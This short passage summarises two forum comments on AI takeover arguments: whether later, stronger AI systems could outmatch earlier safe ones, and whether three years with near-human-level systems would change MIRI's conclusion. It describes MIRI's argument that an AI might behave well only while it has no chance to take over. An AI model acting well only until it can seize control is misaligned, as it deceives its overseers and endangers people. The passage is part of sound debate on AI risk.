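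A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* points out that even if the first highly capable AI is safe, every later one must be safe too, or the existing ones must be able to stop it. If Ord is right that a lead of a few months could grow very large, the defenders might be hopelessly outmatched even though they started with AI of their own.

A commenter on a forum copy of *The Problem* asks whether MIRI's conclusion would change if people had three years to work with nearly human-level systems before superintelligence arrived. Three years would be enough to fix a great deal of software and require approvals for the most dangerous equipment, but it might not be enough to find out whether a superintelligence would be loyal. MIRI argues that an AI's good behaviour while it has no chance of taking over is little evidence of what it would do if it had one.
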